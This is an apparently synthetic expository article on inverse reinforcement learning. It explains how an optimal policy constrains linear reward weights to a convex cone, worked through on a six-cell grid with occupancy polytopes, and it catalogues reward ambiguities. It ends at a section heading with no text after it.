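# Which linear reward functions make a policy optimal, and how few demonstrations or comparisons identify them

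## Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In the inverse problem, someone observes behaviour that is already good and tries to infer which reward function it is good for. Preference learning is closely related, but works from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal. When rewards have a simple linear form, this set can be drawn as a geometric shape.

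The problem arises wherever behaviour is easier to produce than to describe. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, lane position and many other factors. Both could drive, but they did not believe they could write the trade-off down as numbers. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, adds examples from outside robotics, such as an economist who wants to recover workers' preferences from the job offers they accept, or a health researcher who wants to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit.

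### The forward problem

The standard model of a task that unfolds over time is the Markov decision process. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) includes an example small enough to work through by hand, a grid with two rows of three cells. The top-left cell is the exit, where the episode ends. The top-middle cell is grey, and the other five, including the exit, are white.

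The states are the situations the agent can be in, here the six cells. The actions are the moves it can make, here up, down, left and right. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action. In this grid every move succeeds, except that a move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Brown and Niekum set γ = 0.9, so a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value and a reward two steps away for 81%. A full description also includes a distribution over starting states.

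For each state, a policy π gives the action to take or the probabilities of several actions. Two functions measure how good a policy is.

V(s) = expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, starting from s₀ = s and following π

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ × expected V(s′), where s′ is the state that follows action a

The value function V gives the expected discounted reward from a state when the agent follows a given policy. Q gives the expected discounted reward when the agent takes a particular action in that state and follows the policy afterwards. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. The return of a policy is its value averaged over the starting states.

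### Linear rewards and feature counts

A linear reward has the form R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of k numerical features of the state s and w is a list of k weights, one for each feature. In Abbeel and Ng's driving example, the features might include whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane. The weights express how much each feature matters relative to the others. In the grid, φ is (1, 0) for a white cell and (0, 1) for the grey one, so with w = (w₀, w₁), w₀ is the reward for a white cell and w₁ is the reward for the grey cell. Rewards can also depend on the action, with features φ(s, a), and the algebra is the same.

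Linearity makes the return easy to handle. Substitute the reward into the definition, then take w outside the sum and the expectation, which is allowed because w never changes:

return(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)]

= w·E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's discounted feature counts, meaning the total amount of each feature the agent expects to encounter, with later encounters weighted less. Abbeel and Ng call it the feature expectations. A policy affects its return only through these k numbers.

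Suppose the agent starts in the top-right cell of the grid. It can cut through the grey cell to the exit, or take a detour along the bottom row that passes only through white cells. The detour passes through five white cells, so its counts are 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 = 4.0951 for white and 0 for grey. The shortcut's counts are 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 for white and 0.9 for grey. If a white cell is worth −1 and the grey cell −3, the detour returns about −4.10 and the shortcut −4.51, so the detour is better. If the grey cell is worth −2 instead, the shortcut returns −3.61 and becomes the better route.

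An observer who assumes a linear reward must know the features, and the features must be sufficient, meaning that some choice of w reproduces the true reward exactly. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward is instead w·φ(s) plus a leftover term, the policy from their algorithm does worse than the expert's by at most a multiple of that term's largest magnitude. This bound covers the policy's performance but does not guarantee that the algorithm recovers the right weights.

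The reward must be linear in the features, but it need not be linear in the state, because a feature can be any function, such as the square of the speed or an indicator that jumps from 0 to 1 when two cars touch. In a finite problem, giving every state-action pair its own indicator feature makes every possible reward function linear in the features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses this setting, where the feature counts are, up to a factor of 1 − γ, the share of discounted time the agent spends on each pair, known as the occupancy measure. The drawback is that every pair adds an unknown weight. Coarser features reduce the number of weights. One of Abbeel and Ng's test grids has 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, but they use one feature for each block of 16 × 16 cells and so need only 64 weights.

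### The inverse question and its trivial answer

In the inverse problem, the observer knows the states, actions, transitions, discount and features, but not the weights w. She sees optimal behaviour, and Kang stresses that her record of it contains states and actions but never rewards. She must work out which w could have produced that behaviour.

Setting w = 0 makes every policy optimal, because every policy then has a return of 0·μ(π) = 0 and they all tie. The zero vector therefore fits any behaviour. If an agent's true weights are some w⋆ other than zero, then w⋆ and 0 both fit its behaviour, and so does 2w⋆, since doubling every reward doubles every return and preserves their order. The inverse problem therefore never has a unique solution for an agent whose true weights are nonzero.

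Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and treated it as a key issue in all three of their algorithms. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace the observation back to Russell in 1998 and note that it holds even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. More demonstrations of the same policy in the same environment do not solve the problem, because infinitely many rewards still fit them, as Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) point out in *Reward Compatibility*. The set also contains useless rewards other than zero. Kim and colleagues give the example of a reward that is the same for every state-action pair, which cannot distinguish the demonstrated behaviour from anything worse.

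The problem is better posed when the goal is to find every weight vector w under which a policy is optimal. These vectors form the policy's consistent set. Brown and Niekum call it the behavioural equivalence class; Lazzati and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues, call it the feasible set or feasible reward set, with small differences in how they scale the rewards. Lazzati and colleagues describe it as all the objectives that the expert may be pursuing.

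### Two kinds of evidence, and the shape they cut out

Evidence about w comes from demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstration is a state-action pair, or a whole trajectory, taken from an optimal policy. If the agent chose action a in state s, then a was at least as good there as any other action b, so Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, b). A comparison is a statement that one trajectory is preferred to another, and neither has to be optimal. Both are assumed here to be free of error, though real people misjudge and contradict themselves.

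Comparisons turn into algebra most directly. Suppose somebody prefers the detour in the grid to the shortcut. Then w·μ(detour) ≥ w·μ(shortcut), or

w·(μ(detour) − μ(shortcut)) ≥ 0.

The vector in brackets is the difference vector, the feature counts of the preferred choice minus those of its alternative. Here it is (4.0951 − 1.81, 0 − 0.9) = (2.2851, −0.9). Dividing by 0.9 gives the equivalent inequality 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0.

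Each pair of weights is a point in the plane, with w₀ on the horizontal axis and w₁ on the vertical axis. The inequality keeps the points on or below the line w₁ = 2.539w₀. These points form a half-space (in two dimensions, a half-plane), which is the set of all w satisfying one inequality w·x ≥ 0. The difference vector x is perpendicular to the line and points into the half-plane. The boundary line of any such inequality passes through the origin, because w = 0 gives w·x = 0 for every x.

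One comparison still leaves half the sheet, but the optimal policy in Brown and Niekum's grid also heads for the exit from every cell. If white cells had positive reward, the agent would have no reason to leave, since it could stay and collect that reward indefinitely. This gives a second inequality, −w₀ ≥ 0, which keeps the left half of the sheet. A weight vector must satisfy both inequalities, so it must lie where the two halves overlap. This region is a wedge about 21 degrees wide at the lower left, with its point at the centre. One edge runs straight down and the other runs down and to the left along the steep line. Brown and Niekum checked the remaining states and actions and found that none of them narrows the wedge further, so the two inequalities describe the policy's consistent set exactly. The weights (−1, −3) lie inside the wedge and (−1, −2) lie outside it, which agrees with the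 returns worked out earlier.

The wedge is a convex cone. It is a cone because multiplying any member by a positive number gives another member. It is convex because the straight line between any two members stays inside it, so if two sets of weights both make the detour best, any average of them does too. Every half-space whose boundary passes through the centre has both properties, and so does any intersection of such half-spaces. With three features, the wedge looks like a pyramid that has no base and extends outward forever. With more features it can't be drawn, but the inequalities have the same form. Kim and colleagues write theirs as r·(d_e − d) ≥ 0, where r is the reward vector, d_e is the expert's occupancy measure, and d runs over every occupancy measure that some policy could achieve. A short derivation with the Q-function turns an entire optimal policy into a finite list of such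 inequalities.

### Three different things to recover

People who want to "learn the reward" may want any of three things, and it is easy to slide between them.

One possible goal is to recover the true weights w⋆, but optimal behaviour in one environment cannot identify them. In the grid, (−1, −3), (−10, −30) and (−1, −300) all make the agent go round by the bottom row, so no amount of observation can tell them apart. Brown and Niekum seek the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches a task, and they reject recovering the true reward as a naive way to state that goal.

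They may only want a policy that performs well. The yardstick is then the policy loss, the return lost, under the true reward, by acting optimally for the inferred one:

loss = w⋆·(μ(π⋆) − μ(π̂))

where π⋆ is optimal for the true weights and π̂ for the inferred weights. Small loss is possible with hardly any knowledge of w⋆. Abbeel and Ng look for a policy whose feature counts lie within a distance ε of the expert's. Its return then differs from the expert's by at most ε for every weight vector whose entries have absolute values summing to 1 or less, and the true weights are among these by assumption. They say openly that their algorithm need not find the true reward. For someone who wants a car to drive acceptably on the road where the expert drove, this may well be enough. But the result is a policy for that one environment, and if the roads change it offers little to reason from.

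Or they may want the consistent set of the optimal policy, which is the main subject from here on. Demonstrations can determine this set exactly, unlike the true weights. The set also captures the full range of goals that would have led to the same behaviour, information that a single good policy lacks.

Recovering the consistent set does not quite guarantee a good policy. Weight vectors inside the wedge give zero policy loss, but on the edges the loss depends on how the learner breaks ties. Brown and Niekum's statement that any weight vector in the set gives zero policy loss, provided the reward is not constant across states, therefore does not always hold. For example, w = (0, −1) lies on the edge that runs straight down. It gives white cells zero reward, so the detour is optimal, but so is pacing back and forth between two white cells forever. If the true weights are (−1, −3), pacing returns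 −10 and the detour returns −4.10, so a learner that chooses pacing has a policy loss of 5.90, even though w is in the consistent set and its reward is not constant.

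## From an optimal policy to a set of half-spaces

Two inequalities were enough to describe the wedge in the six-cell grid. For any environment, a general method has to find every inequality that a policy implies and show that the list is complete. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives such a list for any finite Markov decision process. It uses the fact that, in ordinary reinforcement learning, changing one action at a time is enough to check whether a policy is optimal.

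### Why single changes are enough

Take a policy π that picks one action π(s) in each state s, and let V and Q be its value functions under some reward. Then π is optimal exactly when

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, b) for every state s and every action b.

The right-hand side is the value of taking b once, in state s, and then following π. This test seems too weak because it checks only one deviation at a time. Another policy might differ from π in many states, and perhaps two deviations in a row increase the value even though neither does alone.

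To see that this can't happen, suppose all the inequalities hold and let σ be any other policy. Since V(s) = Q(s, π(s)), taking σ's action instead of π's gives V(s) ≥ R(s) + γ × expected V(s′). The same bound applies to V(s′), and to the value of the state after that. After n steps,

V(s₀) ≥ E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁)] + γⁿE[V(sₙ)],

where σ generates the states. The last term shrinks to zero as n grows, because V is bounded in a finite problem and γ is below 1. What remains is σ's value, so σ does no better than π from any state.

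The same argument proves the other direction. If Q(s, b) > Q(s, π(s)) for some state s and action b, let σ be the policy that always takes b in s and copies π everywhere else. Unrolling with the inequality reversed shows that σ has a higher value than π from s, so π is not optimal.

In the grid, an agent in the bottom-right cell could go up to the top-right cell and then left through the grey one. This route departs from the optimal policy twice. With weights (−1, −3), its return is about −5.06, compared with −3.44 for walking left along the bottom row. An observer doesn't need to check the route separately, because the inequalities for the two single changes already exclude it.

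### From Q-values to half-spaces

With a linear reward, the step that turned a policy's return into w·μ(π) also gives Q(s, a) = w·μ(s, a). Here μ(s, a) holds the discounted feature counts for an agent that starts in s, takes a, and follows π from then on. The optimality condition becomes

w·(μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every state s and every action b.

The vector in brackets is a difference vector, so each inequality defines a half-space, and the consistent set is the intersection of these half-spaces. Brown and Niekum state this as a theorem and credit it to Ng and Russell. Their short proof derives the inequalities from the optimality of π. The unrolling argument proves the converse, that any w satisfying every inequality makes π optimal.

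When b is π(s), the inequality is 0 ≥ 0. That leaves |A| − 1 inequalities for each state and |S|(|A| − 1) in total, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. In the grid, that is 6 × 3 = 18. Three of them are for the exit, where there is nothing left to choose, so they are also 0 ≥ 0. The remaining 15 replace a comparison with all 4⁵ − 1 = 1,023 other deterministic policies.

Both sides of each inequality use the feature counts of the same policy π, so the inequality is linear in w. Comparing π(s) with the best the agent could do after taking b would not give a linear inequality, because the best continuation depends on the unknown w and its value is the maximum of w·μ over all possible continuations. An observer would then have to solve a new planning problem for every weight vector she wanted to test.

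With π's counts on both sides, the difference vectors don't depend on w, so she can compute them before considering any weights. Using π's counts after b loses nothing, because whenever all the inequalities hold, π is optimal and is therefore a best continuation after b as well. One policy evaluation, which calculates how π behaves from each state, is enough for the whole list. Brown and Niekum start from known weights, so they must also solve the forward problem once to find the policy. An observer who already knows the policy can skip that step.

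For a policy that randomises to be optimal, every action it takes with positive probability must be optimal. If it sometimes takes a and sometimes a′ in state s, two opposite inequalities apply, and together they force w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)) = 0. If the agent in the grid tossed a coin in the top-right cell to choose between the detour and the shortcut, only weights with w₁ = 2.539w₀ and w₀ ≤ 0 would fit, and the wedge would collapse to a single ray. Brown and Niekum assume that a stochastic optimal policy gives equal probability to all optimal actions, so in their setting the teacher's full policy shows every tie between optimal actions.

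### Computing the feature counts

The counts follow a recursion much like the one for values. Write μ(s) for the counts from s when the agent follows π throughout.

μ(s) = φ(s) + γ × expected μ(s′), where s′ follows action π(s)

μ(s, b) = φ(s) + γ × expected μ(s′), where s′ follows action b

The first line is a system of |S| linear equations for each feature. Once it is solved, the second line needs only substitution. Reinforcement learning researchers often call these counts successor features. Brown and Niekum point out that an agent can estimate them from experience, without a model of the transitions, even when the states are continuous. A continuous problem has infinitely many inequalities, so they suggest sampling a representative set of starting states. Even with exact counts, the sample can miss an inequality that the sampled ones don't imply, and the resulting set of reward functions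 is then too large.

For a finite problem, matrices give the whole list at once. Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors φ(s). Let T_π be the matrix whose row for s holds the probabilities of each next state under π, and let T_a be the same matrix for an agent that takes action a everywhere. If M stacks the counts μ(s) as rows, the first line of the recursion is M = Φ + γT_πM, and therefore

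M = (I − γT_π)⁻¹Φ.

The matrix I − γT_π is invertible because γ is below 1. Its inverse equals I + γT_π + γ²T_π² + …, so the (s, s′) entry of the inverse is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows π.

Subtracting μ(s, b) from μ(s, π(s)) cancels φ(s), since the agent collects the features of s whatever it does next. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same cancellation with the reward R(s) at the start of the proof. Both remaining terms carry a factor γ, which divides out as long as it is positive. The result is Ng and Russell's matrix form, here with the linear reward Φw in place of a general reward vector R:

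(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹Φw ≥ 0 for every action a.

The inequality applies to each row separately. Row s in the block for action a defines the half-space for replacing π(s) with a. If the features also depend on the action, the φ terms no longer cancel, and the difference vector becomes φ(s, π(s)) − φ(s, a) plus γ times the difference in expected later counts.

Since every condition is linear in w, a linear-programming solver can find a member of the set. Course slides from Brown University (2024) write the problem as a linear program with no objective function.

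### The six-cell grid in full

Brown and Niekum's optimal policy goes down from the top-right cell, left along the bottom row and up into the exit. From the grey cell it goes left into the exit. They count the exit's reward once, on arrival, so the exit's feature counts are (1, 0) and its rows in the transition matrices contain only zeros.

We get the other counts by working backwards from the exit. The bottom-left cell has a white count of 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, the bottom-middle cell has 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71, and so on round to the top-right cell. The grey cell has one grey visit followed by a discounted visit to the exit, so its counts are (0.9, 1).

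Each inequality comes from taking the counts of the cell the policy's move leads to and subtracting the counts of the cell the alternative move leads to. In the top-right cell, for example, the policy leads to the bottom-right cell and a left move leads to the grey one, so the difference is (3.439 − 0.9, 0 − 1) = (2.539, −1). The table gives every inequality divided by γ.

| Cell | Policy's move | Counts (white, grey) | Inequalities from the other moves |
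|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | none | (1, 0) | none |
| Bottom left | up | (1.9, 0) | left or down: −0.9w₀ ≥ 0; right: −1.71w₀ ≥ 0 |
| Bottom middle | left | (2.71, 0) | up: w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0; right: −1.539w₀ ≥ 0; down: −0.81w₀ ≥ 0 |
| Bottom right | left | (3.439, 0) | up: −1.3851w₀ ≥ 0; right or down: −0.729w₀ ≥ 0 |
| Top right | down | (4.0951, 0) | left: 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0; up or right: −0.6561w₀ ≥ 0 |
| Grey | left | (0.9, 1) | up: 0.1w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0; right: −3.0951w₀ ≥ 0; down: −1.71w₀ ≥ 0 |

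Twelve of the 15 inequalities are multiples of −w₀ ≥ 0. They come from moves that would keep the agent among the cells for longer without changing how often it sees the grey one. The remaining three all put a ceiling on w₁, and when w₀ is zero or negative the lowest ceiling is 2.539w₀. This leaves

−w₀ ≥ 0 and 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0.

The second inequality is the one that the earlier comparison of the detour with the shortcut produced. With γ kept as a symbol, that comparison reads

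w₀ + γw₀ + γ²w₀ + γ³w₀ + γ⁴w₀ ≥ w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₀.

Cancelling the terms that appear on both sides and dividing by γ gives (1 + γ² + γ³)w₀ ≥ w₁. The coefficient of w₀ depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.9 it is 1 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.539, but at γ = 0.5 it is only 1.375, because the extra steps of the detour lie in the future and are discounted more heavily. An observer who assumed γ = 0.5 would therefore conclude that the grey cell could be much less unpleasant.

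The treatment of the exit matters even more. If the agent kept collecting the exit's reward at every later step, the exit's counts would be (10, 0), and so would those of every other white cell. The twelve inequalities on w₀ would become 0 ≥ 0, and the other three would become w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0. The consistent set would then be a half-plane instead of a wedge 21 degrees wide, even though the grid and the arrows are the same.

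### Policies as points, rewards as directions

There is a second way to see the same set, which starts from the policies instead of the individual states. It represents each policy by its occupancy measure d, the list of discounted time shares for the state-action pairs. Such a list must satisfy two conditions to come from some policy. No share can be negative, and the flow through each state must balance:

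total share of s = (1 − γ) × probability of starting in s + γ × share arriving in s from all pairs.

These conditions are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the convex hull of the deterministic policies' occupancy measures and shows that it lies in a flat space of dimension |S|(|A| − 1). With two states and two actions, for example, an occupancy measure has four entries, but the two balance equations leave two free. If the agent can start in either state, the polytope is a quadrilateral with one corner for each of the four deterministic policies.

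On this polytope, a policy's return is r·d, up to the factor 1 − γ, where r lists the reward of every state-action pair. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward enters only in this linear step, not in calculating d from the policy. Finding an optimal policy therefore means finding a point of the polytope farthest in the direction r. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recovers a policy from that point by dividing each pair's share by the total share of its state.

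The inverse problem is to find the directions r in which no point of the polytope lies farther out than the demonstrator's point d_e. This is the set of r that satisfy r·(d_e − d) ≥ 0 for every point d of the polytope, and Kim and colleagues identify this set as the normal cone at d_e. The sharper a corner of the quadrilateral, the wider its normal cone. The normal cones of the four corners together fill the plane and overlap only along their edges.

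The dimension of the polytope, |S|(|A| − 1), equals the number of half-spaces in the theorem. If a deterministic policy visits every state, exactly that many entries of its occupancy measure are zero, one for each action it does not take. Raising one of them from zero moves the point along an edge of the polytope, towards the policy that changes only that action. A linear function that does not increase along any edge leaving a corner has its maximum at that corner. The half-space theorem therefore needs only one condition for each of these edges, whereas the definition of the normal cone compares the policy with every point of the polytope.

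A policy that randomises lies on an edge or a larger face, or in the interior. Kim and colleagues show that a reward makes such a policy optimal only if it gives the same return at every point of the smallest face containing d_e, which is why the coin toss earlier reduced the wedge to a ray.

### A certificate of optimality

The normal cone as defined has infinitely many conditions. Comparing d_e only with the polytope's corners makes the number finite, but there can be |A| to the power |S| corners. Kim and colleagues avoid the list altogether by using linear-programming duality. They also scale the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, which does not affect the argument. A reward r belongs to the consistent set exactly when there are numbers v(s), one for each state, such that

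v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ × expected v(s′) for every state s and action a, and

(1 − γ) × average of v over the starting states = r·d_e.

The first condition makes v(s) an upper bound on what any policy can achieve from s, by the same unrolling argument as before. The second makes the average of this bound over the starting states equal to what the demonstrator achieves. Any v that meets both conditions is therefore a certificate that no policy does better than the demonstrator. Conversely, if the demonstrator is optimal, the optimal value function is such a certificate.

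This version has |S| extra unknowns, one equation and |S||A| inequalities, all linear in r and v together. The conditions depend on the demonstrator only through d_e, which an observer can estimate from recorded trajectories. The observer must also know or estimate the transitions.

The certificate contains the half-spaces. The bound is exact only if the first condition holds with equality at every state-action pair the demonstrator uses. If he visits every state, those equalities make v equal to his value function V. The remaining inequalities are then V(s) ≥ Q(s, b), the same ones the derivation started from.

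### What a few features do to the picture

So far r could be any list of rewards. If the reward must be a linear combination of k features, r = Φw, where Φ now has one row for each pair. The consistent set then consists of the weights w for which Φw lies in the normal cone. The features also project the polytope into k dimensions, where each policy appears as its vector of feature counts μ. The consistent set is the normal cone of this projection at μ(π).

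In the grid there are two features, so the shadow can be drawn on paper. If the agent always starts in the top-right cell, the counts of all 1,024 deterministic policies lie in a quadrilateral with corners at

- (4.0951, 0), the detour;
- (1.81, 0.9), the shortcut;
- (10, 0), wandering among white cells forever;
- (1, 9), entering the grey cell and bumping against the wall forever.

Two edges meet at the detour's corner. The edge to the shortcut gives the half-space 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0, and the edge to endless wandering gives −w₀ ≥ 0. The wedge where both inequalities hold is the normal cone at this corner.

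The shadow loses information. From the bottom-right cell, an agent can go up, left and left, or left, up and left. Both routes have counts (2.629, 0.81), so they earn the same return under any weights on these two features. Another route starts in the top-right cell, enters the grey cell, and then goes down and round to the exit. Its counts, (3.1951, 0.9), lie in the interior of the quadrilateral, so it is optimal only for w = 0. If every pair had a separate reward, some non-constant reward would make this route optimal.

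An observer who saw an agent take this route would therefore conclude that either the two colours do not capture what the agent cares about or the agent is not optimal. A consistent set containing only useless rewards is a warning that the model is wrong. An observer with one feature for every pair can never get this warning from a deterministic policy.

### Optimality from one starting point

The half-space theorem requires π to be optimal from every state. The occupancy measure d_e depends on where the agent starts, and it is optimal if the agent does as well as possible on average from there. This is a weaker requirement when the agent never reaches some states. Two policies that differ only in states they never visit have the same occupancy measure, and as Karwowski and colleagues note, the choice of action in those states is arbitrary.

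In the grid, the size of the consistent set depends on where the agent starts. Suppose it always starts in the bottom-left cell and goes straight up to the exit. This is optimal whenever both weights are zero or negative, so the consistent set is a wedge of 90 degrees. If the agent starts in the bottom-right cell, the set is given by w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ w₀, a wedge of 45 degrees. Only a start in the top-right cell gives the full policy's wedge of 21 degrees, even though the agent still never enters the grey cell.

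For a fixed start, taking the full list of half-spaces and dropping those for unvisited states can leave the set too large. If the agent starts in the bottom-left cell, the inequalities at that cell require only w₀ ≤ 0. The weights (−1, 5) satisfy this, but under them the agent should go right, then up, and stay in the grey cell forever, for a return of 38.6 instead of the −1.9 it gets by following π. The inequality for moving right doesn't exclude these weights because it covers only a single move right followed by a return to π, under which the agent turns straight back and heads for the exit. The inequalities at the other cells, which are in the full list, do exclude them.

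The certificate gives the right answer here because v must be an upper bound on the best possible value even in states the demonstrator never reaches. The difference disappears if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, since a policy can then be optimal on average only if it is optimal from every state. The grid experiment by Kim and colleagues meets this condition because the agent starts in a uniformly random cell.

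## What the set leaves open, and how inverse reinforcement learning chooses from it

An observer who knows every half-space still has infinitely many rewards to choose from. Whether this matters depends on what she wants the reward for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, formalise this with two functions of the reward. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, and let g(R) be whatever the observer wants to compute from R. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g.

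Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal policy that takes every optimal action with positive probability contains exactly the information needed to find all optimal policies in the same environment. The remaining ambiguity about the reward is therefore harmless if we only want to plan in that environment, but all of it matters if we want to know the reward itself, because we are trying to learn what the agent cares about.

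### The ambiguities one by one

The zero vector is in every consistent set, and it makes every policy optimal. A learner that plans with it in the grid may therefore choose any policy, including entering the grey cell and bumping against the wall forever. If the true weights are (−1, −4), that policy returns −37 from the top-right cell, while the detour returns −4.10.

Rescaling the weights by a positive factor, say from (−1, −3) to (−10, −30), doesn't change how they rank policies. The scale matters when a designer adds another reward, such as a bonus of 2 for each visit to the grey cell. The first pair then becomes (−1, −1), which makes the shortcut best. The second becomes (−10, −28), and the agent still takes the bottom row.

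Adding a constant c to the reward of every state adds c times the discounted number of steps to the return. If the task never ends, the discounted number of steps is 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, so the shift does not change how policies rank. Kim and colleagues rely on this when they scale rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1.

In the grid, however, the episode ends at the exit, and the detour takes longer than the shortcut. Subtracting 1 from both of the weights (−1, −3) gives (−2, −4), which makes the shortcut better, with a return of −7.22 against −8.19 for the detour. Adding 2 instead gives (1, −1), and the optimal policy is then never to exit. Adding a constant c to both of the original weights keeps them in the consistent set only if c is between about −0.30 and 1. Whether a constant shift is a real ambiguity therefore depends on how the observer models the end of the episode.

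**Potential-based shaping.** Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Skalse and colleagues credit this transformation to Ng, Harada and Russell, who proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that it preserves the optimal policies in every environment. The proof is a telescoping sum. Along any path, the added terms are

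γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so these terms cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, and the agent's choices can't affect it. V(s) and Q(s, a) both fall by Φ(s), so the difference between the Q-values of two actions in the same state doesn't change.

For example, suppose the bottom-right cell of the grid has a potential of 5 and every other cell has a potential of 0. This adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward for entering that cell and subtracts 5 from the reward for every move made from it. For an agent that walks through, the two changes cancel, because a loss of 5 one step later is worth 4.5 when it enters. Someone reading the new reward might think the agent is attracted to the bottom-right cell, although its behaviour gives no evidence of this.

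If every state has the same potential k, shaping adds γk − k to every reward, so a constant shift is a special case of shaping. Skalse and colleagues require terminal states to have potential 0, which rules out a nonzero constant potential when the episode can end. This agrees with the result in the grid.

Shaping makes a linear reward ambiguous only if the features can express the added term. That term usually depends on where the agent goes next, and a reward on states alone can't reproduce it unless every action in a state leads to the same expected potential. In the grid, every cell has a move that bumps into the wall and leaves the agent in place. Neighbouring cells must therefore have equal potentials, so all six have the same potential k. The reward then changes by −0.1k in each ordinary cell and by −k at the exit, where nothing follows. The exit is white, like most of the ordinary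 cells, so the two colours can express this change only when k = 0, and shaping adds no ambiguity to the wedge.

If the exit has its own feature, adding any multiple of (0.1, 0.1, 1) to the weights, listed as white, grey and exit, does not change how policies rank. Adding the vector once raises the detour's return by 0.3439 from its four white cells and 0.6561 from the exit, a total of 1. It raises the shortcut's return by 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.81 = 1, and that of endless wandering by 0.1 × 10 = 1. Adding ten times the vector to (−1, −3, −1) gives (0, −2, 9). No behaviour in this grid can distinguish these two sets of weights, although the first penalises every step and the second penalises only grey cells and rewards reaching the exit.

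**Directions that no pair of policies distinguishes.** The vector (0.1, 0.1, 1) is an example of a more general ambiguity. Let u be a direction in weight space for which

u·(μ(π) − μ(σ)) = 0 for every pair of policies π and σ.

If every policy earns the same total reward under the weights u, then w and w + u rank policies the same way for every w, and the consistent set contains a whole line in the direction u. Redundant features produce such directions. Suppose an observer adds a third feature that equals 1 in every cell. It is the sum of the white and grey features, so she can add 1 to both colour weights and subtract 1 from the new one without changing any reward. Features outside the agent's control also produce such directions. In a driving task that never ends, rain falls at the same times whatever the driver does, so the weight on rain can take any value without changing the ranking.

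If every state-action pair has its own feature, shaping accounts for all of these directions. The occupancy measures have |S||A| entries but lie in an affine subspace of dimension |S|(|A| − 1), provided each state can be reached by some policy. The coefficients of the |S| flow equations span the |S| directions perpendicular to this subspace. For each state, the coefficients of its equation are, up to sign, the shaping term for a potential of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere.

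Skalse and colleagues also let rewards depend on the state the agent arrives in, which adds another ambiguity. If a move ends in one of two cells with equal probability, a reward of +1 for one and −1 for the other has the same expected value as no reward. The features φ(s) and φ(s, a) don't depend on the arrival state, so this ambiguity doesn't arise here.

**The width of the cone.** The weights (−1, −3) and (−1, −300) both lie in the wedge, but neither rescaling nor shaping turns one into the other. Both make the same policy optimal, but they rank the other policies differently. Under (−1, −3), the shortcut returns −4.51, which is better than the −10 from endless wandering. Under (−1, −300), the shortcut returns about −272, and wandering is much better. An observer who knows only the optimal policy therefore can't tell whether the agent would prefer the shortcut or wandering, although its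 behaviour in a second environment may reveal this.

### What goes wrong on the boundary

Even in the original environment, a learner who plans with a reward w from the set may return a policy other than the demonstrated one. The definition of the set guarantees only that the demonstrated policy is optimal under w, and other policies may be optimal too. Brown and Niekum derive their Proposition 1, that any non-constant reward in the set gives zero policy loss, directly from this definition, which does not rule out such ties.

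The weights (0, −1) are already a counterexample, because under them wandering forever among the white cells scores the same as taking the detour. A learner who wanders loses 5.90 under the true weights used so far, (−1, −3). The rest of this section assumes true weights of (−1, −4), and the loss stays the same because neither route enters the grey cell.

Brown and Niekum's rule of giving all optimal actions equal probability does not fix this. Under (0, −1), any move that doesn't enter the grey cell is optimal, so a learner that follows the rule takes a random walk over the white cells until it reaches the exit. Starting from the top-right cell, its return under the true weights is about −8.78, a loss of 4.68.

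The loss is smaller on the wedge's other edge. At (−1, −2.539), the only tie is between going down and going left in the top-right cell. A learner who goes left takes the shortcut, which returns −5.41 under (−1, −4), a loss of 1.31.

Requiring the reward not to be constant excludes only the zero vector in this grid, because a constant reward has w₀ = w₁ and the wedge meets that line only at its tip. Both edges of the wedge remain. In a task that never ends, the requirement also excludes the nonzero constant rewards, which make every policy tie, but the rest of the boundary remains.

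### Two ways to repair the claim

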